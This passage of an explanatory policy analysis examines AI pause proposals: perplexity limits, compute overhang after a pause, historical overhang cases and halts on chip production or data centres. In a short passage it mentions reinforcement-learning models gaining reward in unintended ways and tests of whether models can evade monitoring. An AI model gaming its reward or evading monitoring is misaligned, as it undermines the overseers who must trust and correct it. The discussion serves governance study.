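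In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest another reason for the mismatch. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while perplexity hardly changes. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports, and the researchers present the idea only as a possible explanation.

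METR also looked at the loss curve that Anthropic published on 4 December. Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, but the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling before then. The two companies test their models on different text, so outsiders can't compare the scores directly.

### Kaplan's three criticisms

Perplexity describes a model before the later stages of training, in which reinforcement learning improves its ability to solve problems and write code. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them:

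1. Perplexity doesn't register the gains from reinforcement learning.
2. The score depends partly on how developers set up training and format the test, so they can change the number without changing what the model can do.
3. A limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous than progress through pre-training.

Kaplan supports the first criticism with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. oaoage's figures include four OpenAI models:

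| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores 12 points below o3. A limit of 0.90 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss sets a minimum for its capabilities but not a maximum.

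These comparisons show that a perplexity limit would leave a lot of room for progress, but not that pre-training has stopped mattering. Raschka thinks pre-training gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model use it, so reinforcement learning may eventually need a better base model. Nobody knows how far reinforcement learning can go without one. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models might be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build still more capable AI under the same limit.

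The third criticism is harder to test. A model trained by reinforcement learning can learn to get its reward in ways its designers didn't intend. A limit that made reinforcement learning the main legal route to better AI could slow progress and still make each new model riskier. Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, and adds that no solid science of alignment exists yet.

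Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity doesn't account for advances outside pre-training. Larsen and colleagues list three other difficulties from Pachocki's post: scores are hard to compare between companies, a score doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. They think an independent body could make scores comparable by testing every company's models on the same text. Pachocki did not say who would judge whether a company had complied.

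### Ivanov's estimate of the remaining progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would still be possible under a perplexity limit. Companies rarely release the base versions of their closed models, so Ivanov used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The sample has 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. It includes every reasoning model with an Epoch index score and an available base model, except one that was too big for Ivanov's hardware.

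Ivanov measured how well each base model predicted text written after its training data ended, and adjusted the scores for the different ways that models divide text into tokens. A linear formula then related the capability of the finished model to its base model's perplexity and its release date:

capability score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The constant c is the yearly gain among models with the same perplexity. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 index points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores.

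Over the same period, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, with a 90% interval of 11.6 to 14.9. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the result carried over to a real limit, a 10-point improvement that normally takes nine months would take about 17.

Ord had objected that OpenAI measured perplexity on code, which newer models train on more heavily than older ones did. Ivanov used web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection of text, and got a similar estimate from each. Some bigger changes to the method, such as using models from only one developer, moved the estimate further, but 52% stayed within the margin of error every time.

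### Why a real limit might slow progress less, or more

Ivanov concludes that a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, but is far from certain that this holds for the best closed models or once a limit is in force. In 2025 and 2026, developers divided their money and staff among three ways of improving models: pre-training, later training and longer reasoning. Under a limit, they would have strong reason to move people and chips from pre-training to the other two. Progress at fixed perplexity would then probably be faster than 6.9 points a year.

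OpenAI's history suggests how much faster progress could be. The 22-point gain between GPT-4o and o3 took less than a year, with almost no change in perplexity, though Anthropic's index may not match Epoch's exactly. Mowshowitz argues that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the move to reasoning models. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have barely slowed OpenAI during those years.

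Other considerations point to slower progress. Reasoning models were new in 2025, and developers may already have made the easiest gains. Many open-weight developers also relied on distillation from closed models, whose base models kept improving throughout the period Ivanov covers. Those base models would stop improving under a limit that bound every company. Ivanov's release date also reflects everything that changed over time, including improvements to base models that perplexity doesn't capture.

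The 52% figure is still the best available estimate of the share of progress that a perplexity limit would not affect, but it reflects how developers behaved when pre-training was unrestricted. For the leading companies, the shift of staff and chips to reinforcement learning seems the strongest of these effects, so limiting perplexity alone would probably slow them by less than half.

### Combining the limits

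Larsen and colleagues favour a perplexity limit despite these problems, since even an incomplete one would gain time and companies could improve it later. They would support it much more strongly if it came with restrictions on research into pre-training algorithms. A cap on research compute could partly serve as such a restriction, because it would slow both the search for new methods and the growth of reinforcement learning.

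Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measurements. Faisal reports that these include a capability score taken after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the figures for models that the public can't use.

A limit on the capability score of finished models would have stopped o3 as well as GPT-4.5. If research continued, it would also leave more progress unused than a perplexity limit would, because developers would have to hold back improvements in later training as well as in pre-training.

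Faisal also describes a proposal from Amodei that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before they use it for AI research. Anthropic took a related step in late November, delaying the pre-training of its next model by six weeks. A waiting period would interrupt the loop in which each model helps to build the next, and auditors could verify it from the same logs that Dean and Larsen propose. But the model would already exist, and the company could use it for research as soon as the wait ended.

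## How large would the jump be when a pause ends?

Suppose AI capability rises by 10 points a year on some scale, and a one-year pause holds it at 100. Without the pause, it would have reached 110 by the end of that year and 120 a year later. If developers raise it to 115 in the first year after the pause, AI is improving faster than before but is still below the old trend. If they raise it to 120, it is back on the trend, and if they raise it to 125, AI is more capable than it would have been without the pause.

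The pause has still delayed AI in the 115 case and has brought it forward in the 125 case, although critics of a pause tend to call all of these a jump. Most of what accumulates during a pause can only bring AI back towards the trend, because it consists of chips and methods that would have existed anyway. To push AI above the trend, a pause would have to increase something beyond what it would have been without one. For example, it might move engineers from building large runs to improving methods, or end in a crisis that makes governments spend far more on AI.

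### Effective compute after six months, one year and five years

Belrose assumed that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, and so quadruples in five. This matches an older Epoch AI estimate of 2.46 years for graphics chips in general. For machine learning chips, computing per dollar doubled slightly faster, every 2.07 years.

The table uses two rates of algorithmic progress. The first is 3× a year, the lowest of the usual estimates. The second is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies efficiency by √3, or about 1.7, each year.

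| Progress at a constant budget | Six months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, at Belrose's rate | 1.15× | 1.3× | 4× |
| Algorithms at 3× a year | 1.7× | 3× | 243× |
| Algorithms at half that speed | 1.3× | 1.7× | 16× |
| Chips and algorithms, full speed | 2.0× | 4.0× | 972× |
| Chips and algorithms, half speed | 1.5× | 2.3× | 62× |

If algorithmic progress at full speed is 6× a year, the five-year total would be about 31,000×, compared with 350× at half speed. Over a long pause, the speed of algorithmic research therefore matters far more than the speed of hardware progress.

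These multiples cover all the progress between the start and the end of the pause. The jump on the day it ends is much smaller, because under a limit counted in FLOP the better methods have already reached legal models:

jump in effective compute = first large run after the pause ÷ largest legal run during it

If the limit equals the largest training run before the pause, a five-year pause with Belrose's rate of hardware progress and a constant budget would end in a jump of 4× rather than 972×. If governments set the limit a hundred times lower, the jump would be 400×, because developers would also return to the run sizes they had to give up. Methods that help mainly in large runs would add to either figure. Under a limit on perplexity or capability, the jump could be closer to the totals in the table.

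### Better chips, and more of them

Belrose's hardware rate now looks too low. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025. Five years at that rate would multiply it by 7.3, with a 90% range of 4.7 to 12.6. The improvement has also been uneven. The average performance per dollar of chips sold rose by 23% in 2024 and by 91% in 2025. The 2025 rise was larger because buyers had switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The hardware gain from a one-year pause would therefore depend on whether a new generation arrived during it.

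Companies also buy more chips each year. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. It puts the 2023 rate at roughly 6× and finds weak signs that growth has slowed further since. The 2.5× already includes improvements in chip performance, so multiplying it by the 49% would count those improvements twice.

If sales have grown at this rate for some time, a year of sales at the current pace adds about 90% to the stock of chips already in use. Even if annual sales stopped growing when a pause began, the stock would grow more than fivefold in five years, provided owners retired few old chips.

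| What grows | Six months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, at Belrose's rate | 1.15× | 1.3× | 4× |
| Computing per dollar, at Epoch AI's rate | 1.2× | 1.5× | 7.3× |
| Total stock, if chip sales stay flat | 1.5× | 1.9× | 5.6× |
| Total stock, if sales keep growing 2.5× a year | 1.6× | 2.5× | 98× |
| Largest training runs, at the old trend | 2.2× | 5× | 3,125× |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about 5× a year since 2020. Runs can grow faster than the total stock only while developers give them a rising share of it or let them run for longer, so this trend would eventually have slowed even without a pause. For an ordinary pause that limits runs to the size of the largest existing one, the 98× in the row above is a reasonable upper estimate of the jump after five years, assuming the largest run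 uses the same share of the world's chips as before.

Some estimates are much larger. One commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post from August 2023, calculated that a three-year pause would end in a jump of about 32,000×, by multiplying 64× for three generations of better chips, 64× for better algorithms and 8× for budgets that double every year. At Epoch AI's rate of improvement, however, chips would get only 3.3× better in three years. Legal models would already have the algorithmic gain, so removing that as well leaves 3.3× for chips and 8× for budgets, or about 26× in total.

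Even a large increase in training compute raises capability fairly modestly. On Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* scale, 98 times as much training compute adds 0.168 × ln 98, or about 0.77 units. That is roughly three quarters of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the best models would have covered it in 17 months at their former pace of 0.55 units a year. The 4× jump at Belrose's rate would equal about five months of ordinary progress, and a 2.5× jump after a one-year pause would equal a little over three months.

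The same scale gives a rough idea of where a five-year pause would leave AI. Five years at the former pace would add 2.75 units. If research continued at full speed during the pause, better methods would add about 1.5 units in legal models, and the extra chips would add 0.77 when the pause ended. The total of about 2.3 units would leave AI about eleven months behind the old trend. If research ran at half speed, the total would be 1.5 units, and AI would be more than two years behind.

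A five-year pause could end in a sudden jump in capability worth more than a year of progress and still leave AI less capable than it would have been without the pause. This calculation extends a scale that researchers fitted to models up to 2025, and it ignores the feedback from automated research.

### Gan's model of catching up

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, includes that feedback. Gan's model follows one AI developer from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. Capability F, which runs from 0 to 1, rises at the speed

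dF/dt = φ(F) × (research compute)^ε

φ(F) measures how much the current model helps with research, and it grows tenfold over the path. The exponent ε, the elasticity, is one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed. The developer's total compute doubles every six months with or without a pause. Research capacity, the second factor in the formula, therefore doubles every year.

During the pause, the developer does no capability research at all. It then resumes with the same share of a larger stock of chips. The dates of all later milestones follow from

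e^(γ × new date) = e^(γ × old date) + e^(γ × start) × (e^(γ × length) − 1)

where γ is the growth rate of research capacity, "start" and "length" describe the pause, and all times are in months. When capacity doubles every 12 months, e^(γ × t) is simply 2^(t/12). For a 12-month pause at the very start, the end of the path moves from month 18 to the month t at which

2^(t/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(12/12) − 1 = 2.83 + 1 = 3.83

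This gives t = 12 × log₂ 3.83, or about 23.2 months. The pause delays the end by 5.2 months, which matches the figure in Gan's appendix.

If one unit is the research capacity the developer would use in the first year, the whole path takes 1.83 units. Capacity doubles during a one-year pause, so the year after the pause would supply two units, and the developer would finish the path in a little over 11 months. The formula gives these results for other pauses at the start.

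| Length of pause | End of the path | Delay | Time from restart to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 18 | None | 18 months |
| Six months | Month 20.4 | 2.4 months | 14.4 months |
| One year | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months | 11.2 months |
| Five years | Month 61.0 | 43 months | 1 month |

In every row, the developer improves its AI faster than before but stays behind where it would have been without the pause. This is true of any pause in Gan's model, because the term the pause adds to the formula is always positive. The gap shrinks as development continues. After a one-year pause, the first new milestone arrives 12 months late, the halfway point six months late and the last one 5.2 months late.

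With a five-year pause, 18 months of development take place in one month, which is the outcome critics fear most. But the formula includes no minimum time for building a data centre or for training and testing a model, so this row mainly shows that the formula can't be right for long pauses. Gan also describes the numbers as a scenario rather than estimates, and several of them, including the elasticity, are assumptions.

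Slower growth in compute would weaken the catch-up. If compute grew 2.5× a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for chip sales, and the path still took 18 months without a pause, a one-year pause would delay the end of that path by 6.7 months instead of 5.2. But an ordinary training pause would probably cause a shorter delay than the pause in Gan's model, which stops all capability research, because researchers could still look for better methods.

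*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a rather different model with a similar tendency. It measures AI capability by the length of software tasks, in the time they take people, that AI can complete half the time. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments and on the algorithms already known, and that the number of researchers doesn't limit it. In their equations, the level of algorithms settles onto a path set by research compute, and at recent growth rates half of any deviation disappears within months. If research compute kept growing during a pause, AI would therefore return to its old trend fairly soon after the pause ended. But they also find that halving the growth of compute halves the growth of capability, so AI would not return to the old trend if the pause slowed the growth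 in chips.

### Would companies keep buying chips?

In Gan's model, the developer has four times as much compute after a one-year pause because its chips keep growing in number and quality, regardless of the rule. Gan lists this assumption among the limits of the analysis. If compute grew half as fast on a logarithmic scale during the pause and then returned to its former rate, the developer would have twice as much compute at the restart and would reach the end of the path 8.4 months late. If compute did not grow during the pause, the delay would be the full 12 months.

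*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause would reduce investment in almost everything AI development needs. Companies would order fewer chips, chip makers would spend less on research and new factories, and fewer people would enter the field. The post notes that buyers could not get enough chips even during the boom of 2023, which suggests that manufacturers expand cautiously. They might be even more cautious if their biggest customers could no longer train larger models.

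Commenters replied that Nvidia also sells graphics cards for games, that customers would keep using existing models, and that chip research would take years to slow down because companies have already committed the money. One guessed that a pause on only the largest runs would leave 90% of the overhang problem. According to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading labs. A limit on training runs would not directly affect most of the demand for that compute.

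Still, much of the current spending is a bet on future AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then need outside money to keep expanding, and lenders might be less willing to provide it if the law prevented better models. AI could remain profitable during a pause and still not justify 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales.

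A six-month pause would probably have little effect on demand for chips, because most orders would already be in place, but a five-year pause would probably reduce it a lot. Lower demand would therefore shrink the jump most after long pauses, when it would otherwise be largest. If sales growth fell from 2.5× to about 1.6× a year for five years, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, the stock of chips would grow about 19-fold instead of 98-fold. The overhang would be much smaller, but still bigger than the one Belrose predicted from cheaper chips alone.

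### How quickly could developers use the extra chips?

A developer with enough chips for a very large training run still has to connect them, supply them with power, adapt its software to the new scale and collect enough training data. Whitfill and colleagues note that real progress must lag behind new compute, if only because training takes time, but their model omits this delay.

Training need not take long. Epoch AI lists a data centre in New Carlisle, built by Amazon for Anthropic, with the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. If each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the site could finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in three weeks. A run 98 times larger would take more than five years, so a developer that wanted to use the whole gain from a long pause would need a far bigger site or a way to train across many sites.

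Whether such sites would exist depends on what companies built during the pause. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, partly because bigger sites make it easier to train better models. Under a ban on larger runs, companies would have less reason to concentrate their chips, since they can serve customers from many smaller sites. The New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion. One with 98 times the computing power would cost roughly $470 billion even if all its costs fell at the rate Epoch AI gives for chips, and few companies would spend that much on a site for training they were forbidden to do. After a short pause, companies would hardly need new sites, because an existing one could complete a run only 2.5 times larger in a couple of months.

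*Against "argument from overhang risk"* adds that many steps have to happen in order, so extra chips can't always shorten them. If developers expected AI to go from roughly human level to far beyond it in about two years without a pause, a pause would shorten that period only if they could use up the overhang in much less than two years, which the post considers unlikely.

A commenter objects that research on methods and tools would continue throughout the pause, so developers could prepare much of this in advance. They could also design large runs on paper and test the software on existing models. After a long pause, six months or a year of preparation seems more likely than the single month in Gan's formula, but developers could shorten it if they knew the end date.

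### Lifting a pause gradually

Governments could raise the limit on training runs in steps instead of ending the ban all at once. But Belrose expects a hurried or haphazard exit, and thinks even a gradual one would speed up developers' access to better hardware.

A gradual exit has that effect only if governments let developers catch up. If the limit rose 5× a year, as fast as the largest runs used to grow, AI would improve at about its old speed and stay permanently behind the old trend. After a five-year pause with uninterrupted growth in chips, the limit would take 6.6 years to reach what the hardware allowed, or 3.3 years if it rose 10× a year. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, the faster schedule would speed up progress by only about a fifth, since better methods supply much of the progress in both cases.

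Gan's model contains a similar rule for research. A developer that restarts after a one-year pause has four times as much compute, so it can follow its original path exactly if it uses an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half. A government that enforced the lower share would remove the jump. The rule becomes impractical after longer pauses, though. After five years of doubling every six months, the share would have to be about 0.05%, far smaller than the auditing error of about 6% that Dean and Larsen expect.

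*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives some support to Belrose's prediction of a disorderly exit. It analyzes the economics of an agreement in which two rival countries pause together while their chips continue to accumulate. The weaker country is six months behind. If it secretly restarted research at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it restarted after two years, it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have 16 times as much compute.

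As this warning time shrinks, each country has to pay for closer monitoring of the other. With the values Gan assumes, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to the countries after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that point to 31.8 months. If a pause ended because one side no longer trusted the other, it would probably not be lifted on an orderly schedule. The AI Futures Project has proposed a verified pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040. That is longer than either figure, so the pause would need cheaper monitoring or other terms that make the agreement last.

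Governments may also lift a pause only in part. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger argues that temporary bans tend to last because the people who won the ban still support it when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposes it has less money and influence than before. When a ban does end, some restrictions usually remain. The rules for recombinant DNA research, for instance, are still tighter than they were before the pause of 1974. Lasting restrictions would reduce the jump, though Heninger's examples don't include a technology that rival powers considered decisive for their security.

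### Did other technologies catch up after a pause?

Heninger mainly asks whether an overhang has ever appeared in another technology. Many technologies depend on an input that improves separately, as cars depend on engines. If a law or war stopped progress in such a technology but not in its input, the technology should have improved unusually fast afterwards.

Heninger searched two collections of historical data for technologies that followed a clear trend, paused, and then grew rapidly back to the trend. One collection has 135 entries, most of which record how a technology's cost and production changed over time. The other has 21 case studies of possible sudden advances. Together they supplied several hundred graphs. When a graph showed this kind of pause and recovery, Heninger checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether a better input had caused the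 recovery. Heninger also considered technologies that governments had banned and later legalised.

The closest match was the land speed record. Drivers stopped breaking it in 1939, when war diverted industry to other work. Apart from a new record in 1947, they made little progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and record speeds rose very quickly for two years. The record did not quite reach the old trend, and another pause followed. Even this example is weak, because few people spent much money on the record. With a bigger prize, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

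Progress in optical cables fits the expected graph better, since it paused and then returned fully to the trend. But nobody had stopped their development. The next generation of cables needed three improvements at once, and progress resumed when engineers had all three. OpenAI's faster pre-training in 2026, after two years of difficulty, may be a similar case. These cases show that progress can speed up after a delay, but not what happens after a ban.

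Industry in general became more efficient during the 13 years of Prohibition in the United States. Heninger could not find comparable costs of producing alcohol from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

Readers of the post proposed the US Navy as another example. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted battleship construction, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Aircraft improved greatly in the meantime. In one data set, the navy's total tonnage grew from about 2 million in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. The new fleet relied heavily on aircraft carriers.

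Heninger then examined tonnage figures for many countries, which seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He later concluded that the figures were unreliable, since they mixed warships with support vessels and active ships with reserves, and were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. The treaty also may not have caused the American growth, since the United States was fighting a world war and would have built a huge fleet anyway. The case is better evidence that a crisis can multiply spending than that a ban creates an overhang. If an AI pause ended in a similar emergency, larger budgets might push AI above its old trend even though the accumulated chips could not.

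Heninger answers "No" to the question in the post's title and concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. Heninger suggests this is partly because a ban drives away investors and talented people, who may not return when it ends. AI in 2026 has far more paying customers than most young technologies, so this effect would probably be weaker than in Heninger's examples, at least in a short pause.

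A comment on AI Impacts' blog raises a more serious problem with the comparison. Most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, and that research stops during a pause, so nothing accumulates. AI may be limited mainly by compute, which would continue to get cheaper. If so, hundreds of graphs without an overhang are weak evidence about AI, because few involve both a pause with an outside cause and an important input that kept improving. The land speed record involves both, and it showed a partial catch-up.

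The record also differs from AI in who pays for the input. Air forces and airlines paid for better jet engines, and racing drivers were a tiny part of the market. AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, so a long pause on training would slow hardware progress more than a pause in racing could have slowed progress in jet engines.

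## Would pausing chip production remove the overhang?

After a long training pause, most of the jump would come from chips that companies had bought but could not yet use for larger training runs. Governments could prevent this by pausing hardware production too. How well that would work depends on which part of the hardware industry they stopped and how much AI could improve using existing chips.

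### Three kinds of hardware pause

Governments could stop companies from developing better AI chips, from producing AI chips at all, or from adding to the stock in use, for example by banning new data centres.

Stopping chip development would reduce the overhang the least. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the essayist Gwern expects manufacturers to get some further savings from their existing methods before prices stop falling. But factories would keep making the current designs, and even if sales stayed flat, the stock of chips would grow more than fivefold in five years.

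A production halt would hold the number of chips steady, or slowly reduce it as old chips failed. Engineers could keep designing better chips but couldn't have them made. A ban on data centres would leave chip factories open, so new chips might pile up in warehouses or go to countries without a ban.

| What stops | What inspectors check | What accumulates anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Development of better chips | Design teams and laboratories | Chips of existing designs, and better training methods |
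| Production of AI chips | Factories and their suppliers | Better chip designs and training methods |
| New data centres | Building sites and power connections | Unused chips, better chip designs and training methods |

Algorithmic research continues in every case, but developers can use most of the results in their next models straight away unless other rules limit training. A hardware pause could therefore remove most of the hardware overhang without creating a large algorithmic one.

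### The case for a production halt

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett et al., July 2025) outlines a global moratorium on making new AI chips. It argues that the hardware needed for dangerous AI might not exist yet. Forecasters expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold within two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so a halt could keep developers from ever getting enough.

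Only a few dozen factories can make the most advanced chips, and these factories are expensive, large and fragile. Barnett adds in the 2026 paper that a handful of suppliers provide the special memory and the lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Barnett doubts that anyone will soon find a way to make AI chips without such factories, because new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

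A halt would also be easier to verify than a limit on training, because inspectors would only need to check whether anyone was making new chips, not what existing chips were computing. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to confirming that a factory has shut down, since satellite images and electricity use would reveal activity. Checking what a working factory produces would take significant preparation, which favors a complete halt over a partial one. They think that, as a last resort, a country might even impose the halt without waiting for others to agree.

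Knaan Harpaz (2026), in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, makes a similar case, arguing that software is invisible and data centres are easy to hide, but chip factories are not. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute*, which proposes removing existing AI chips as well as the factories, argues that data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Both are partly right, since a very large data centre is hard to hide but a small cluster isn't. Smaller clusters also become more useful as algorithms improve.

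In the July 2025 paper, Barnett and colleagues think that halting chip production might delay dangerous AI "by decades" even without limits on algorithmic research, though they say such limits would help.

### How long could a frozen stock hold back AI?

Suppose the first dangerous model needs a thousand times the effective compute that developers have when production stops. With no new chips, better algorithms have to supply the whole increase:

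years = log(1,000) ÷ log(yearly rate of algorithmic progress)

This gives 6.3 years if progress is 3× a year and 3.9 years if it is 6×. For the gap to last 20 years, progress would have to slow to about 1.4× a year, or the gap would have to be about 3.5 billion× with progress still at 3× a year.

Progress probably would slow, because developers made their past gains with research budgets that grew every year. If each gain is harder to find than the last, a constant research effort produces less and less. A simple version of this idea, common in the economics of innovation, gives

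speed of progress after t years = g ÷ (1 + n × t)

where g is the speed before the freeze and n is the rate at which research effort had been growing, both as continuous rates. If effort had doubled every year, n is 0.69, and after five years progress runs at 22% of its original speed. Adding up the progress over time gives the wait for a thousandfold gain:

years = (1,000^(n/g) − 1) ÷ n

| Assumption about research | Starting from 3× a year | Starting from 6× a year |
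|---|---|---|
| Speed doesn't change | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Half speed, on a logarithmic scale | 12.6 years | 7.7 years |
| Effort had grown 1.5× a year, then stops growing | 29 years | 9 years |
| Effort had doubled every year, then stops growing | 111 years | 19 years |

So the claim about decades could be true only if a freeze on chips also froze the total research effort. That is unlikely, because companies could hire more people and run more AI researchers on the same chips as models became more efficient. The last two rows are therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast, and a delay of several years is easier to defend than one of several decades.

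Even if chip production stopped, developers could also get more chips by outbidding other users for existing ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. A company with a 10% share could quadruple its compute by increasing its share to 40%. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, that would give the company the equivalent of 15 months of algorithmic progress.

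Barnett's 2026 paper is less optimistic than the earlier one, concluding that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. The papers don't directly contradict each other, because the later one considers limiting training runs while chip production continues under supervision. Restraining progress is also a stricter goal than delaying the first dangerous model, which might still be far away. But if that model is close, the stricter goal matters, and halting chip production alone can't achieve it.

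### The chips built since 2025

Companies have made many chips since Barnett and colleagues wrote their proposal. Epoch AI's figures imply that chip makers had sold the computing power of about 12 million Nvidia H100s by mid-2025 and 20 million by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, updated in November 2026, reports that computing capacity grew 2.6× in a year. At that rate, the total would now equal nearly 50 million H100s, about four times as much as in July 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's total supply at the end of 2025.

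This fourfold growth equals 15 months of algorithmic progress at 3× a year, or nine months at 6×. A production halt starting now would provide that much less time than one that started in July 2025, even before counting the improvement in algorithms since then. The newer chips are also better at running AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for this work grew 4.6× in the year when general computing capacity grew 2.6×. That matters if the main danger comes from large numbers of AI agents doing research rather than from a single very large training run.

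The existing stock of chips could support much larger training runs than those of 2026. If there is a three-month delay between sale and use, about 40 million H100-equivalents are running now. A developer with a tenth of them, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could perform about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were each trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, or 1/140 of that amount. The developer would have to connect chips at many sites and stop using them for customers and experiments, so this estimate is a physical upper limit rather than a forecast.

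Leicht, a critic of pauses, argues in *Press Play To Continue* that there is "little to no 'compute overhang'" today because AI progress keeps running into hardware shortages. This is compatible with the calculation, since the chips are busy with other work that their owners would have to give up to train a much larger model. But a training pause might encourage companies to plan for that, and a production halt would not remove the chips they would use.

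Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so the growth in chips doesn't disprove the original premise. The premise looks weakest under the broad definition in Barnett's 2026 paper, which counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop another that causes direct harm. AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, so enough hardware for such a model may well exist. The premise is more plausible for an AI far beyond human ability in every field.

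### Other uses, cost and politics

The same chips run weather models, medical imaging and scientific simulations. They also run the systems that recommend posts and advertisements, which used about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025. Knaan Harpaz accepts that a halt in chip production would disrupt all of this and cost trillions of dollars, but points out that existing machines would keep running.

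A production halt might hurt other chip users more than AI developers. If supply were fixed while demand rose, prices would go up, and the developers with the most revenue could outbid universities and hospitals. Prices for chip time already rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, which attributes the rise mainly to growing demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. A halt could therefore take chips away from harmless work before it took any from frontier research, unless governments also limited how AI developers used their chips.

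Pausing chip production would have a large effect on the wider economy. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. Fortune (2025) reported that the chip industry had avoided a serious slump because of the AI boom. Knaan Harpaz expects a halt to cause a severe market correction and probably a recession, and argues that the cost will grow if governments wait.

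These costs help explain why MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 doesn't include a production halt, although three of its authors had outlined one four months earlier. Scher and colleagues would let factories keep making AI chips because the benefits are large, and would rely on monitoring to limit the dangers, so hardware would keep accumulating. They name a ban on all new AI chips as an alternative if governments can't track production or prevent smuggling.

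In 2026, opposition to data centres became one of the most popular positions in American AI policy, mainly because of electricity bills, noise and pollution. This partly challenges Nora Belrose's judgement in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a ban on better chips is politically infeasible. But few of the opponents want to stop chip production, and many might accept new data centres that were built elsewhere or paid for their own power.

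### The 2026 proposals to stop building data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the US Senate on 25 March 2026. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, sponsored the House version. The bill would ban building or upgrading any site used to develop or run AI at scale. The ban would also cover sites that use more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or racks supplied with at least 20 kilowatts each.

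The ban would have no fixed end date. It would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, protecting workers from losing their jobs to AI, and sharing the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and local communities would have the right to reject them. One of the new laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly.

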